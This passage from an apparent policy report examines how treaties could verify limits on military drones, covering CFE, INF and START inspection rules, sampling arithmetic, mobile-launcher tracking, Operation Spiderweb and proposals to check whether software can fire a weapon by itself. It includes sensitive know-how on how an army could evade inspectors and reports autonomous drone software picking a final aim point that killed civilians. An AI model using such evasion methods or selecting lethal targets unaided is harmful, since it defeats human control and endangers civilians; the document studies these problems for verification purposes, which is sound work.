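Very little data exchange remains. A separate 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to comply. On the day New START expired, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) urged both countries to continue at least these notifications. The notifications reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack, but they don't show how many missiles either side has.

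### What existing rules collect on drones

Two arrangements still gather information on conventional weapons, and both cover drones only marginally. The Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, is a politically binding agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They exchange data every year on their units and major weapons, and each must accept up to three inspections a year and a number of visits to check its data. The document has no separate category for drones, so a state that wanted to report a large armed drone would have to list it as a combat aircraft. Russia stopped supplying its data in 2023.

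Governments use the UN Register of Conventional Arms to report the major weapons they exported and imported in the previous year. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody inspects the entries. Since 2016, the Register's category for combat aircraft has explicitly included uncrewed ones. A long-range attack drone that crashes into its target may belong under missiles instead, because that category includes remotely piloted vehicles that can carry a warhead at least 25 kilometres. But the Register mainly covers transfers between states, so a state that builds drones at home from imported motors and circuit boards does not have to report them, although it may add its holdings and domestic purchases.

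The CFE Treaty's definitions might have covered some drones. The treaty defined a combat aircraft as a fixed-wing aircraft armed and equipped to engage targets, with no mention of a pilot, and on a plain reading that covers an MQ-9 Reaper. It defined an attack helicopter as a rotary-wing aircraft with guided weapons and an integrated aiming system. Read literally, this definition might even cover some armed quadcopters. A new treaty would need categories written for drones, so that a quadcopter costing a few hundred dollars doesn't count toward the same limit as an Apache.

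### A declaration for the brigade

The brigade in the earlier example has 600 remotely operated strike drones in two depots. A declaration modelled on those under the CFE Treaty would give the number of drones by type, the unit that holds them and the coordinates of both depots. It might also list the control stations, the launchers and the cryptographic hash of the approved software.

The parties would also need a category for drones that look alike but differ in what they can do. The CFE Treaty had such a category for armoured vehicles that shared a chassis with a troop carrier but had no room for an infantry squad. States declared these "look-alikes" separately, and they did not count toward the treaty's ceilings. An inspector could have the hatches opened and see whether a squad would fit. A remotely operated drone that also has an autonomous version is a similar look-alike, but opening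 it would tell an inspector much less, because the two versions may differ only in their software.

Each declared drone would also need an identifier. Most factory-made drones already have a serial number, and civilian ones in the United States and the European Union generally have to broadcast an identifying code in flight. Armed forces would not accept a broadcast that helps an enemy find their drones, so inspectors would read the code in the depot. The parties would have to decide which part carries the code, because crews build and repair small drones from interchangeable frames, motors and circuit boards, and can turn three damaged drones into two working ones in an afternoon. They could agree to count the flight controller, the board that steers the drone, as the drone, just as New START treats the first stage as the missile. Many of these boards have a processor with a unique number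 set at the factory, which is harder to swap than a sticker.

The codes should also be random, because consecutive numbers would reveal how many drones were being produced. Allied economists worked out German tank production this way during the Second World War, using the serial numbers on captured tanks. A dishonest owner could put the same code on two drones at different depots and show inspectors only one. Inspecting both depots at the same time would make that harder.

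Identifiers are most useful away from the depots. If every permitted drone has a registered code, then any drone without one is a violation, whether inspectors find it on an exercise, in a customs shed or as wreckage in a field. They can recognise it as undeclared without knowing how many others exist.

Notices of change would be much harder to keep up. Under the CFE rule, the brigade would send a notice whenever its stock had changed by 60 drones since the last yearly declaration. In peacetime, that might happen a few times a year. A brigade fighting a war like the one in Ukraine can lose 60 drones in a day and receive as many the next morning. A notice sent within five days would describe a stock that had already changed several times. Older treaties could treat the yearly figure as mostly stable because missiles and tanks last for decades.

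Drone inspections would need different rules about containers from those in the CFE Treaty. CFE inspectors had no right to open a container if any of its dimensions was under two metres, or to enter a room whose only door was two metres wide or less if the escorts objected. These limits protected secrets without affecting the count, because a tank would not fit in such a container or through such a door. They would, however, exempt every box of small drones in both depots. A drone treaty would have to let inspectors open boxes, or adopt New START's presumption about canisters and count each box of a declared type as full unless the owner showed otherwise.

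The delay between inspectors naming a site and reaching it would also matter more. Nine hours is little time to move a tank battalion unnoticed, but plenty to drive 600 quadcopters elsewhere. The CFE rule about explaining absences would help with declared drones, since the brigade would have to say where they had gone and let inspectors follow. But the brigade could remove any drones above the declared number without leaving a gap to explain.

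### How many drones must inspectors examine?

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so they take a sample. Let N be the number of declared drones, d the number that break the rules, and n the number that inspectors pick at random and examine. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible sample, and the top counts the samples that happen to miss all the forbidden drones. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of finding nothing, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of finding something.

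If an army declares 1,000 drones, 50 of which have forbidden software, and inspectors examine 45 drones, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 0.91. If the army declares 100,000 drones and the other numbers stay the same, the chance drops to about 0.02. Inspectors would have to examine roughly 4,500 drones to raise it back to 0.9.

The sample needed depends mostly on the proportion of drones in violation and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. Violations are harder to find in the larger fleet because their number has stayed at 50 while the fleet has grown a hundredfold. If 5,000 of its drones were in violation, the same share as in the smaller fleet, examining 45 would again give about a 90 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling therefore suits Nitze's standard, since a militarily significant violation in a large fleet would probably involve a sizeable proportion of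 it. It is less suitable for a treaty meant to protect civilians, because fifty forbidden drones in a fleet of 100,000 could still kill a great many people and would almost certainly escape a sample of that size.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If examining a drone's software catches forbidden code only half the time, the chance of detection in the smaller example falls from 0.91 to about 0.68.

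Real inspectors also choose places first, which can make forbidden drones harder to find if they are kept together. Suppose the 1,000 drones are in 20 depots of 50, and the army keeps all 50 forbidden ones in a single depot. Inspectors with a CFE-style quota visit three depots and examine all 150 drones there. That is more than three times as many drones as before, but the inspectors have only a 15 per cent chance of choosing the depot with the forbidden ones. If they chose three depots at random every year for five years and the forbidden drones never moved, the chance would rise to about 56 per cent.

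A treaty could reduce this problem by letting inspectors draw identifiers at random from the whole list and requiring the army to produce the matching drones. The sample would then reach every depot. But the army would know which drones the inspectors wanted and would have hours to load clean software onto them. The parties would therefore need some way to seal or watch the chosen drones immediately.

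This arithmetic applies only to declared drones. N is the number declared, so a state that declared 1,000 lawful drones and hid 10,000 forbidden ones in barns would pass every sample. A careful cheat would do this, because sampling makes it risky to list forbidden drones. Finding undeclared drones takes challenge inspections, intelligence, informants or the chance discovery of an unregistered drone.

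### Which drones could still be counted one by one?

US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia were each producing about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying around 50,000 a year, and Driscoll wanted at least a million over the following two to three years. His figures are round, he was arguing for a bigger budget, and most of the drones are small. President Putin's figure for Russia in 2024 was lower, at about 1.5 million, but that is still nearly ten times the CFE Treaty's ceilings for all types of weapon combined.

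Notifications would have a similar problem. buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports more than 25,000 notifications under that treaty in ten years, or about seven a day. A country that makes four million drones a year and reported each one as it left the factory would send about 11,000 a day, then another for nearly every drone when it was moved, lost or used. Computers could handle that volume, but soldiers would have to record each loss correctly, often under fire. Even an honest army would make so many mistakes that another army could pass off deliberate false reports as errors.

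Sampling is more practical than counting when the numbers are this large. If one per cent of four million declared drones had forbidden software, inspectors would need to examine only about 230 drones, chosen at random, for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. They would still need to choose from a complete list, which no army could keep in the middle of a war.

The largest systems should be much easier to count and locate. Uncrewed warships and armed aircraft the size of a Reaper cost millions of dollars each, stay in service for years and need ports or airfields. The US Air Force has never had more than a few hundred Reapers. New START's full routine of identifiers on each aircraft, notices of each transfer and inspectors reading codes in a hangar could cover weapons like these with few changes. Satellites would also give some warning of undeclared ones. The same rules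 would fit the uncrewed fighters that several air forces are developing to fly beside crewed jets, at least while air forces buy them in the hundreds.

It is less clear whether long-range attack drones can be counted. Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's output of Geran drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, at about 2,700 a month in 2025, or more than 30,000 a year. The CFE parties could have managed that number of tanks. A Geran is about three and a half metres long and is usually launched from a rail or a vehicle. The CFE exemption would still cover a long box less than two metres high, so inspectors would need the right to open these containers too. In peacetime, parties could probably declare such drones by batch and count them in storage. Once a war began, a party firing thousands of drones a month would change its stock too quickly for any inspection schedule to track.

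Armed ground vehicles and uncrewed boats fall near these, depending on their size. The CFE method of declaring numbers by unit would suit them better than individual notices. Small errors would also be tolerable, since an army whose declaration was off by three vehicles would have to explain the discrepancy but would have gained little.

Counting small strike drones individually looks impractical. They are cheap, short-lived and easy to assemble from civilian parts, in workshops that need little more than tables and soldering irons. New START capped launchers and bombers at 800 but set no limit on spare missiles, which suggests counting something scarcer than the drones, such as control stations or trained crews. That could work for piloted drones, since a brigade with 40 control stations can fly only a limited number at once. But autonomous drones do not each need a pilot and a station,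 so the count would be least informative for the weapons the treaty was meant to limit.

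## What changes when systems are mobile and dispersed?

Mobile weapons are safer to declare than fixed ones but harder to count. When a state hides a fixed system, such as a missile in a concealed silo, the main task in verification is finding it. But once another state has the silo's coordinates, it can target the silo for decades, so owners have a strong reason not to declare such sites. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, explains that China did not disclose how many fixed long-range missiles it had because an enemy unsure of the number could not be confident of destroying them all.

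A declaration reveals much less when the systems are mobile. An army can declare 40 launchers without revealing where they are, and even an accurate location goes out of date once the launcher moves. The total may still be useful to an enemy, for instance if it shows that stocks are running low.

Confirming that total is harder, because inspectors can count the same item twice or miss it altogether. Suppose the brigade with 300 drones in each of two depots secretly sends 100 from the second depot to a barn. Inspectors count 300 drones at the first depot on Monday. Overnight, a lorry takes 100 of those to the second depot, and on Tuesday the inspectors count 300 there. They have counted 600 drones, but the depots held only 500. The brigade could also keep 100 undeclared drones on the road for both days, and the inspectors would never count them.

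A mobile system's location has to be fairly old before it is safe to share. Li imagined the United States firing submarine missiles at a Chinese DF-31 missile launcher whose position it knew. The missiles would take 14 minutes to arrive, and in that time the launcher could get about nine kilometres away at 40 km/h. Eight warheads would cover every road it could have reached at China's average road density, and 16 would be enough where roads were very dense. Attacking the 20 launchers Li assumed would therefore take at most 320 warheads, and US submarines then carried 1,632 of that type. Mobility protected the launchers only if the United States did not know where they were when it fired, so a notice sent two days after a move carries far less risk than one that gives a current location.

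### How fast the search area grows

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher as it sets off, and nobody sees it again for some time. If it can drive in any direction, it is somewhere inside a circle whose radius is its speed, v, multiplied by the time since the sighting, t:

area = π(vt)²

| Time since last sighting, at 50 km/h | Radius | Area | Roads inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12.5 km | about 490 km² | about 80 km |
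| 1 hour | 50 km | about 7,900 km² | about 1,300 km |
| 3 hours | 150 km | about 71,000 km² | about 12,000 km |

The last column uses Li's figure for China, 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. A heavy launcher mostly has to stay on roads, so searchers can ignore the land between them. The areas in the table are upper limits because roads bend, so a launcher that has driven 50 kilometres is usually less than 50 kilometres from where it started, and because rivers and mountains rule out parts of the circle.

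The area a mobile system could have reached grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so cutting the gap between satellite passes from three hours to 15 minutes makes that area 144 times smaller. When US forces hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991, an expert quoted in a United Press International story in the Los Angeles Times (1991) said that only one suitable radar satellite was known to be in orbit and that it passed over every couple of days. In two days a launcher could have reached any part of Iraq.

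Frequent passes are less useful if the satellite often misses the launcher. Li studied a planned US constellation of 21 radar satellites and found that roadside obstacles would often block their view. On a road with three-storey buildings three metres from the launcher, a satellite had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Rows of trees reduced the chance to almost zero. If a satellite passes every 15 minutes with an independent one-in-four chance each time, the average wait for a detection is an hour, and the search area is back to about 7,900 square kilometres. The radar mode that detects moving vehicles also doesn't register parked ones, so a driver can evade it by pulling over.

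Analysts disagree about how long mobile launchers can stay hidden. MacDonald (2023) argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that existing scholarship vastly underestimates how hard they are to track because it implicitly assumes that crews operate them badly. However, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese radar satellite had tracked a moving ship for a long period from geosynchronous orbit, which is high enough to keep the same region in view without gaps between passes. The ship was a 340-metre tanker on open water, whereas Li estimated the DF-31's launch vehicle at 18 metres. Better tracking would make a declared total easier to confirm, but owners can safely declare a total only while their rivals can't find the launchers.

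### Rules for road-mobile missiles

The INF Treaty and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, restricted where launchers could be, so one launcher seen anywhere else was evidence of a violation. The treaties did not require anyone to follow launchers as they moved. The table draws on the INF text published by the Reagan Library (1987) and the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991).

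| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted places | Declared deployment areas and support sites, or in transit | Restricted areas of up to 5 km², inside deployment areas of up to 125,000 km² |
| Moves between sites | Up to 25 days | Up to 25 days, with no more than 15% of road-mobile launchers (or five, if greater) relocating at once |
| Display on request | Within 6 hours, lasting until 12 hours after the request | Within 12 hours, lasting until 18 hours after the request |
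| Display requests | Six a year | Seven a year |
| Factory monitoring | One plant in each country | Plants making missiles for mobile launchers |

START I allowed a rival to count mobile launchers at their bases while leaving it little hope of finding them all on patrol. At base, up to ten launchers stayed in a restricted area small enough to fit in one satellite image, and the shelters there could not have room for more launchers than the party had declared. On patrol, the launchers could use a deployment area slightly smaller than England.

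The INF Treaty required a party to report a missile's movement within 48 hours after the move ended. The report gave the times and places of departure and arrival, and the missile's position at least once every four days in transit. An attacker could do little with an old route, but the other party could compare it with satellite images taken during the move.

The INF Treaty did not ban longer-range mobile missiles, but some resembled the banned ones, so it required the host country to display them at their bases. The host opened the roofs of the launcher shelters and brought the missiles out for satellites to photograph. It did not choose the base or the day, and if launchers were missing, it had only hours to bring in others from elsewhere.

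In a crisis, START I let either party disperse its launchers as often and for as long as it liked, and suspend notices, inspections and displays during the dispersal. Afterwards, the other party could request two extra displays within 30 days. After exercises, inspectors could also visit a base and check that the launchers present, plus those still away, did not exceed the declared number. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, START I also limited warheads on mobile missiles to 1,100 of the 6,000 allowed in total, presumably because mobile missiles were the hardest to count.

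### Inspectors at the factory gate

Rules about bases don't help find a missile that never goes to one, so negotiators also sought to monitor factories. If monitors count every missile that leaves the plant and inspectors watch every one destroyed, the total can't exceed the original stock plus production minus destruction. A hidden missile would have to be older than the monitoring or come from a secret plant. START I allowed inspectors to check suspect sites for secret assembly.

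From July 1988, the United States stationed inspectors at Votkinsk, a missile assembly plant in the Urals, and the Soviet Union did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant around the clock for as long as 13 years, but they could not go inside. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one gate, with one road and one railway line, where inspectors could weigh and measure it.

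Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range mobile missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25's second stage measured 3.07 metres, 20 centimetres more than the SS-20's. The Americans installed an X-ray system, CargoScan, to examine missiles inside closed canisters, and they could have a canister opened eight times a year.

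Even with one gate and a signed treaty, the two sides had a serious dispute over CargoScan, the X-ray equipment. In March 1990, Soviet officials who objected to its operating procedures sent out three missile railcars without letting the Americans X-ray them. The US Secretary of State protested, and the Federation of American Scientists records that experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. The system was running by the end of the month.

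Inspectors also had to tell the two missiles apart at military bases. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and the United States worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons, which inspectors could measure from outside the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how this worked:

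1. In the summer of 1989, a US team measured known examples of both missiles at two Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings.
2. At later inspections, the team measured each canister and compared the result with those benchmarks.
3. If the difference was no more than 50 per cent, the missile counted as permitted. If it was larger, the host had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, inspectors could choose one canister at random for the host to open.

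The random opening meant that a host that had learned to fool the detector would still risk discovery. Sandia Lab News reports that the parties later approved the equipment for START and New START as well, where inspectors used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

### Why both governments accepted inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that satellites could monitor missiles in silos but not INF missiles, which were smaller and could move at night. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. US officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have used it to study stealth technology, radar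 and manufacturing methods.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for much less. It wanted intrusive access to one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power.

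Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty became possible because both governments came to believe that inspections would do only mild harm to their security. The sequence of events fits this explanation well, but the effect of that change is hard to separate from Mikhail Gorbachev's broader wish to end the arms race. For drones, the useful precedent is that negotiators stopped asking to see everything and looked for one place and one measurement that would settle the main question.

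The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all their declared INF missiles by the end of May 1991. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. But the INF Treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile on a road-mobile launcher. US intelligence had detected the missile, but without inspections the two governments never agreed on the facts. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

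### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. It hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers took near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed.

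Pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, AI software took over and flew them along a planned route. By that account, control of a drone could pass from a pilot to software during a flight.

The bombers were well suited to verification under older treaties because they were large, few in number and based at airfields that satellites had watched for decades. The same qualities made them easy targets. New START did not require Russia to park its bombers in the open, although some commentators claimed after the attack that it did. START I did provide for displays of bombers, but a party could request them no more than twice a year at any one air base.

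The drones would have escaped almost every measure in either missile treaty. They travelled as ordinary freight, and inspectors at Ukraine's depots would have found nothing because the weapons were already in Russia. An hour after leaving a depot, a lorry could be anywhere on the 1,300 kilometres of road calculated earlier. If there is one goods vehicle on each kilometre, searchers would have 1,300 vehicles to check and could not tell the right one from the outside.

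The attack also complicates Nitze's test for a militarily significant violation. If a country makes four million drones a year, 117 are about 0.003 per cent of its annual production, far too few to find by random sampling. They would hardly matter if spread along a front line, but because they were parked beside a nuclear bomber base, they damaged part of a force that Russia could not quickly replace. Negotiators concerned about surprise attack would therefore need to consider where small numbers of drones are, as well as large hidden stocks.

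Spiderweb was a covert wartime operation, and nobody could have expected Ukraine to report it under a treaty. But other states have adopted similar methods. Less than two weeks after Spiderweb, Israel attacked air defences and missile launchers in Iran with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. In December 2025, the US military announced that it had based a squadron of LUCAS attack drones in the Middle East. They are about three metres long, and troops can launch them from catapults or vehicles. Photographs taken in Shanghai that month showed a cargo ship with missile launch cells in shipping containers, although it is unclear whether the Chinese navy has put such a ship into service.

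Small swarms are also in use. The Ukrainian company Swarmer says that Ukrainian units had used its software in more than 100 operations by September 2025, usually with three drones at a time. Soldiers set a target area, and the drones coordinate when each will strike.

### Would the missile rules work for small drones?

Factory-gate monitoring depends on having few factories. Ukraine has around 500 drone makers, and posting 30 inspectors at each would take 15,000 people. The INF rule also let vehicles pass if they were too small to hold a missile, but a quadcopter fits in a courier's van or a rucksack. The formula of stock plus production minus destruction doesn't work when soldiers can turn civilian drones into weapons long after the drones leave the factory.

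A further problem is that a drone's software can change at the front, after monitors have checked the drone at the factory gate, whereas a missile that left Votkinsk as an SS-25 remained an SS-25. Gate monitors could at best record which drones had the cameras and processors that an autonomous mode would need.

Restrictions on deployment areas would work somewhat better. A treaty could ban strike drones from a strip along a border, for example, and any drone found there would be a violation whatever its software. A tip-off or a chance discovery by customs officers could then be evidence of a violation, but the rule would not help anyone find a lorry carrying drones.

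Notices sent after the event would work for bulk transfers between depots in peacetime, but not for losses. Under the INF Treaty, a party that lost a missile in an accident had 48 hours to report it, and the other side could inspect the location. Under a similar rule, a brigade that lost 60 drones in a day of fighting would have to report 60 locations, many of them under fire or behind enemy lines.

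Display on request would work well for large armed drones, which ground crews can line up outside their hangars within six hours. Satellites could not identify small drones laid out on a parade ground. The method is more promising for launch containers. A state could open the lids of its declared containers on request, as the Soviet Union had to open its shelter roofs, and satellites could count the launch cells inside. But ports and roads are full of similar undeclared containers, and a state that wanted to cheat would hide its launchers in those.

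### Where dispersed forces still come together

Long-range attack drones are the best case for monitoring production. Russia assembles many of its Geran drones at one large site, Alabuga in Tatarstan. Even if the whole estimated output of 2,700 a month came from there, monitors would have to count about 90 a day, which is manageable for drones more than three metres long. Ukraine has attacked the site several times, so declaring it would not reveal a secret location. But Russia might split production among smaller plants to evade the monitors or protect against attack.

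Chips come from fewer factories than drones do, but monitoring them is of limited use for verifying limits on drones. Baker considers how states might verify rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, whereas a drone needs only one modest processor. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone, which can look for targets by itself, used a type of commercial Nvidia module also sold for robots and cameras. Sales records might reveal a very large military purchase, but these modules have so many legitimate buyers that counting them would reveal little about weapons.

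Depots remain useful for verification in peacetime, when armies store drones in bulk and keep explosives in guarded magazines, often behind earth banks that satellites can see. Warheads may be easier to monitor than airframes, because a civilian workshop can make a frame but usually can't make military explosives. In wartime an army disperses its drones and explosives to protect them from attack, and crews also arm drones with grenades and mortar bombs that no drone treaty would count.

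Training units are harder to disperse. A drone school needs instructors, airspace and a steady supply of students, and an army that wants thousands of soldiers to use an autonomous mode has to teach them how. Inspectors could count the students, read the syllabus and watch a class without learning where any front-line unit was. They would learn what the army was preparing to do, though not how many drones it had. They would miss a small group trained in secret, like the one behind Spiderweb.

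Counting control stations is becoming less informative even for drones that still have human crews. Swarmer says its system lets three people run an operation that would otherwise take nine. For larger drones, a treaty could count launch vehicles and containers, since a drone without a pilot still has to be launched from somewhere. Small quadcopters can take off from the ground, so peacetime depots and training schools are the most practical places to monitor them.

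## Can an inspector tell whether a weapon is able to attack on its own?

Suppose inspectors are examining a drone at one of the brigade's depots. The most direct way to learn whether it can attack without an operator would be to read all its software. Ukrainian investigators came close to doing this in 2026 with computers from Russian drones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the computers had no encryption, so the investigators could see which kinds of object the drones would attack.

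An army is unlikely to give a rival that much access willingly, and the software may be hard to interpret anyway. Developers train an image-recognition program on examples instead of writing its rules, which produces a huge set of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Researchers are trying to work out what these numbers do, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, their methods do not yet give evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

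*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed avoiding both problems by having inspectors check whether the AI has any way to fire the weapon, without trying to understand the AI itself. The paper presented this and several related methods as ideas for engineers to develop, and they remain proposals.

### Opening the weapon release and little else

Suppose the drone on the bench is designed to drop a small bomb and fly home. It has a radio, a flight controller, a camera, a computer that tracks objects in the camera's pictures, and a release unit made up of a latch and the small circuit board that opens it. Under Mittelsteadt's scheme, the owner opens the release unit to inspectors as a "verification zone" and keeps the other parts closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI, so the owner doesn't have to prove otherwise.

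The inspectors need access to the release unit, its wiring and its code. They trace every route by which a command could reach the latch. The drone fails if a wire runs to the latch from the closed tracking computer, because that computer might send the command by itself. The drone passes if commands can come only from an open part that a person controls. A pass means no AI elsewhere in the drone can drop the bomb, however capable it is.

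Sometimes inspectors may find no way for a person to send the weapon a command. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Russian attack drone that carried a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. Nobody could have sent such a drone a fire command after launch. But a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, so inspectors would still have to find out whether the drone selected its own target.

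Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up in this way, and expects the changes to come gradually as armed forces design new systems. On a small drone, one processor may handle flight, radio commands and bomb release, so there may be no separate wire to trace. Engineers could separate these functions in software, but Mittelsteadt also expects states to keep the operating system secret. Inspectors would then be relying on an operating system they cannot examine to keep the functions separate.

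One-way attack drones are harder still to inspect, because they attack by flying into the target and so have no release unit. The owner would have to open the parts that steer the drone to inspectors. The image tracker sends those parts instructions in the last few seconds even when a person has chosen the target. Inspectors could examine the circuit that arms the warhead instead, but an operator may arm it several minutes before the drone picks a target. The scheme therefore suits an aircraft like the Reaper, which carries missiles under its wings, much better than a quadcopter with a warhead strapped to it.

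### A checkpoint for the fire command

The release unit has to get its orders somehow, and they arrive through the radio, which armies have good reason to keep closed. Mittelsteadt's answer is a checkpoint, a small program between the release unit and the rest of the drone that blocks any fire command without an approved human source. Engineers could build one with digital signatures:

1. The operator presses the fire button at the control station.
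2. The station uses a secret key to sign the command, which adds a code that nobody without the key can forge.
3. The drone's radio passes on the command and its signature.
4. The checkpoint tests the signature and opens the latch only if it is valid.

Inspectors don't need to open the radio, because it only carries the signature and cannot make one. They read the checkpoint's code, which Mittelsteadt expects to be short and simple enough to understand, and confirm that no route to the latch bypasses the checkpoint. In a mixed version, a navigation AI may send target coordinates through the checkpoint, but only a person can send the order to fire.

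Mittelsteadt warned that passing every instruction through one point might slow a weapon down. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) suggests that the delay would be small. It describes a program that checks command messages before they reach a drone's flight software. In tests on a computer that imitated the drone's hardware, the program caught all three kinds of attack the researchers tried. With one common type of flight software, isolating the programs from each other and checking the messages added about six milliseconds, almost all of it from the isolation. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 12 centimetres in that time.

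The isolation also partly addresses the problem of secret operating systems. The test used seL4, an open-source operating-system core that keeps programs apart. Inspectors could examine such a core without seeing the army's own software. However, the program in the test looked for harmful commands and did not determine whether a person had sent them.

A valid signature proves only that something with the key sent the command. Software at the control station could sign commands as easily as a person could, so the station would need its own verification zone, covering everything between the operator's button and the signing key. Inspectors would also need to know that no part of the drone that is closed to them holds a copy of the key.

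A more serious weakness is that an order to fire doesn't necessarily identify a target. Tom's Hardware reports that when a Russian Molniya drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, human operators had launched it towards a petrol station, but software on board selected the final aim point. A checkpoint that required only a human order to attack would have allowed that strike. To prevent such a strike, the operator's signature would have to cover the target as well as the order, and the checkpoint would have to block the attack if the drone was about to hit something else. It could do that only with position data or pictures, which come from the closed parts of the drone. These additions would also make the checkpoint longer and more complicated, weakening its main attraction, which is that an inspector can understand it.

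### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors could also examine the circuit boards instead of the software. They would bring a list of processors made for AI and check whether the release unit contains or connects to one. Mittelsteadt considers this less intrusive than reading code, because inspectors can learn little about a chip's design by looking at it. If they find neither a chip nor a connection, AI probably does not control the release. Mittelsteadt calls the method blunt and recommends it mainly for deciding which weapons need a closer look.

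Mittelsteadt based the idea partly on an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that within five years, 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), here meaning chips that only run AI. In February 2021, Mittelsteadt concluded that inspectors would be able to identify most machines with built-in AI by their chips within five years, or by early 2026.

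Processors recovered from Russian weapons in 2025 and 2026 don't fit the forecast well. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reported that a Shahed attack drone shot down in June 2025 contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer also found in the V2U drone. By August 2026, Ukrainian investigators had linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapon. One version combines up to eight ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor and some dedicated AI circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*. The Jetson Orin is therefore not an ASIC. These are only the weapons that Ukraine recovered and chose to discuss, so they cannot show what share of all military drones carry such computers.

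An inspector with a good list would still recognise a Jetson Orin immediately, so the forecast was partly right. But finding one would reveal little about whether the weapon can attack on its own. Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* reports that Russia uses these computers for tasks ranging from helping an operator in the last part of a flight to finding and selecting targets independently. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* says that a person can also fly the V2U over a mobile phone network. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet 3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* records that a Russian company sought Nvidia AI modules for a reconnaissance drone.

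Inspecting a weapon's hardware may not reveal whether it can attack without human approval, which is the distinction that matters most for a treaty. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that Russia's earlier AI-guided drones generally needed a pilot to confirm the target, while those it tested between May and July 2026 could make the final decision themselves. A drone can use the same camera and processor in either case.

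Finding no AI chip doesn't prove that a weapon can't attack on its own, either. Mittelsteadt warned that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. An army could also add a chip later, since the cheapest Jetson Orin costs $249 and is not subject to the US export controls that cover data-centre chips. Chip inspection should be more useful for large aircraft that need fast processing, provided that inspectors also check what the chip connects to.

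### Recording the code

The checks described so far apply only to one drone on the day it is inspected. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a cryptographic hash of the code they have inspected and compare it with a new hash at the next visit to see whether the code has changed.

This hash covers code that the inspectors have already read, unlike the hash of the brigade's declared software, so a match means that a program they understood is still in place. They learn nothing about the rest of the drone's software, which the army can keep secret.

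A mismatch is harder to interpret, because fixing a spelling mistake changes the hash as completely as adding an autonomous mode. If the hash covered all the software on its drones, an army that updates them every week would fail every comparison. Hashing only the release unit and checkpoint avoids this, as long as the army rarely needs to change them.

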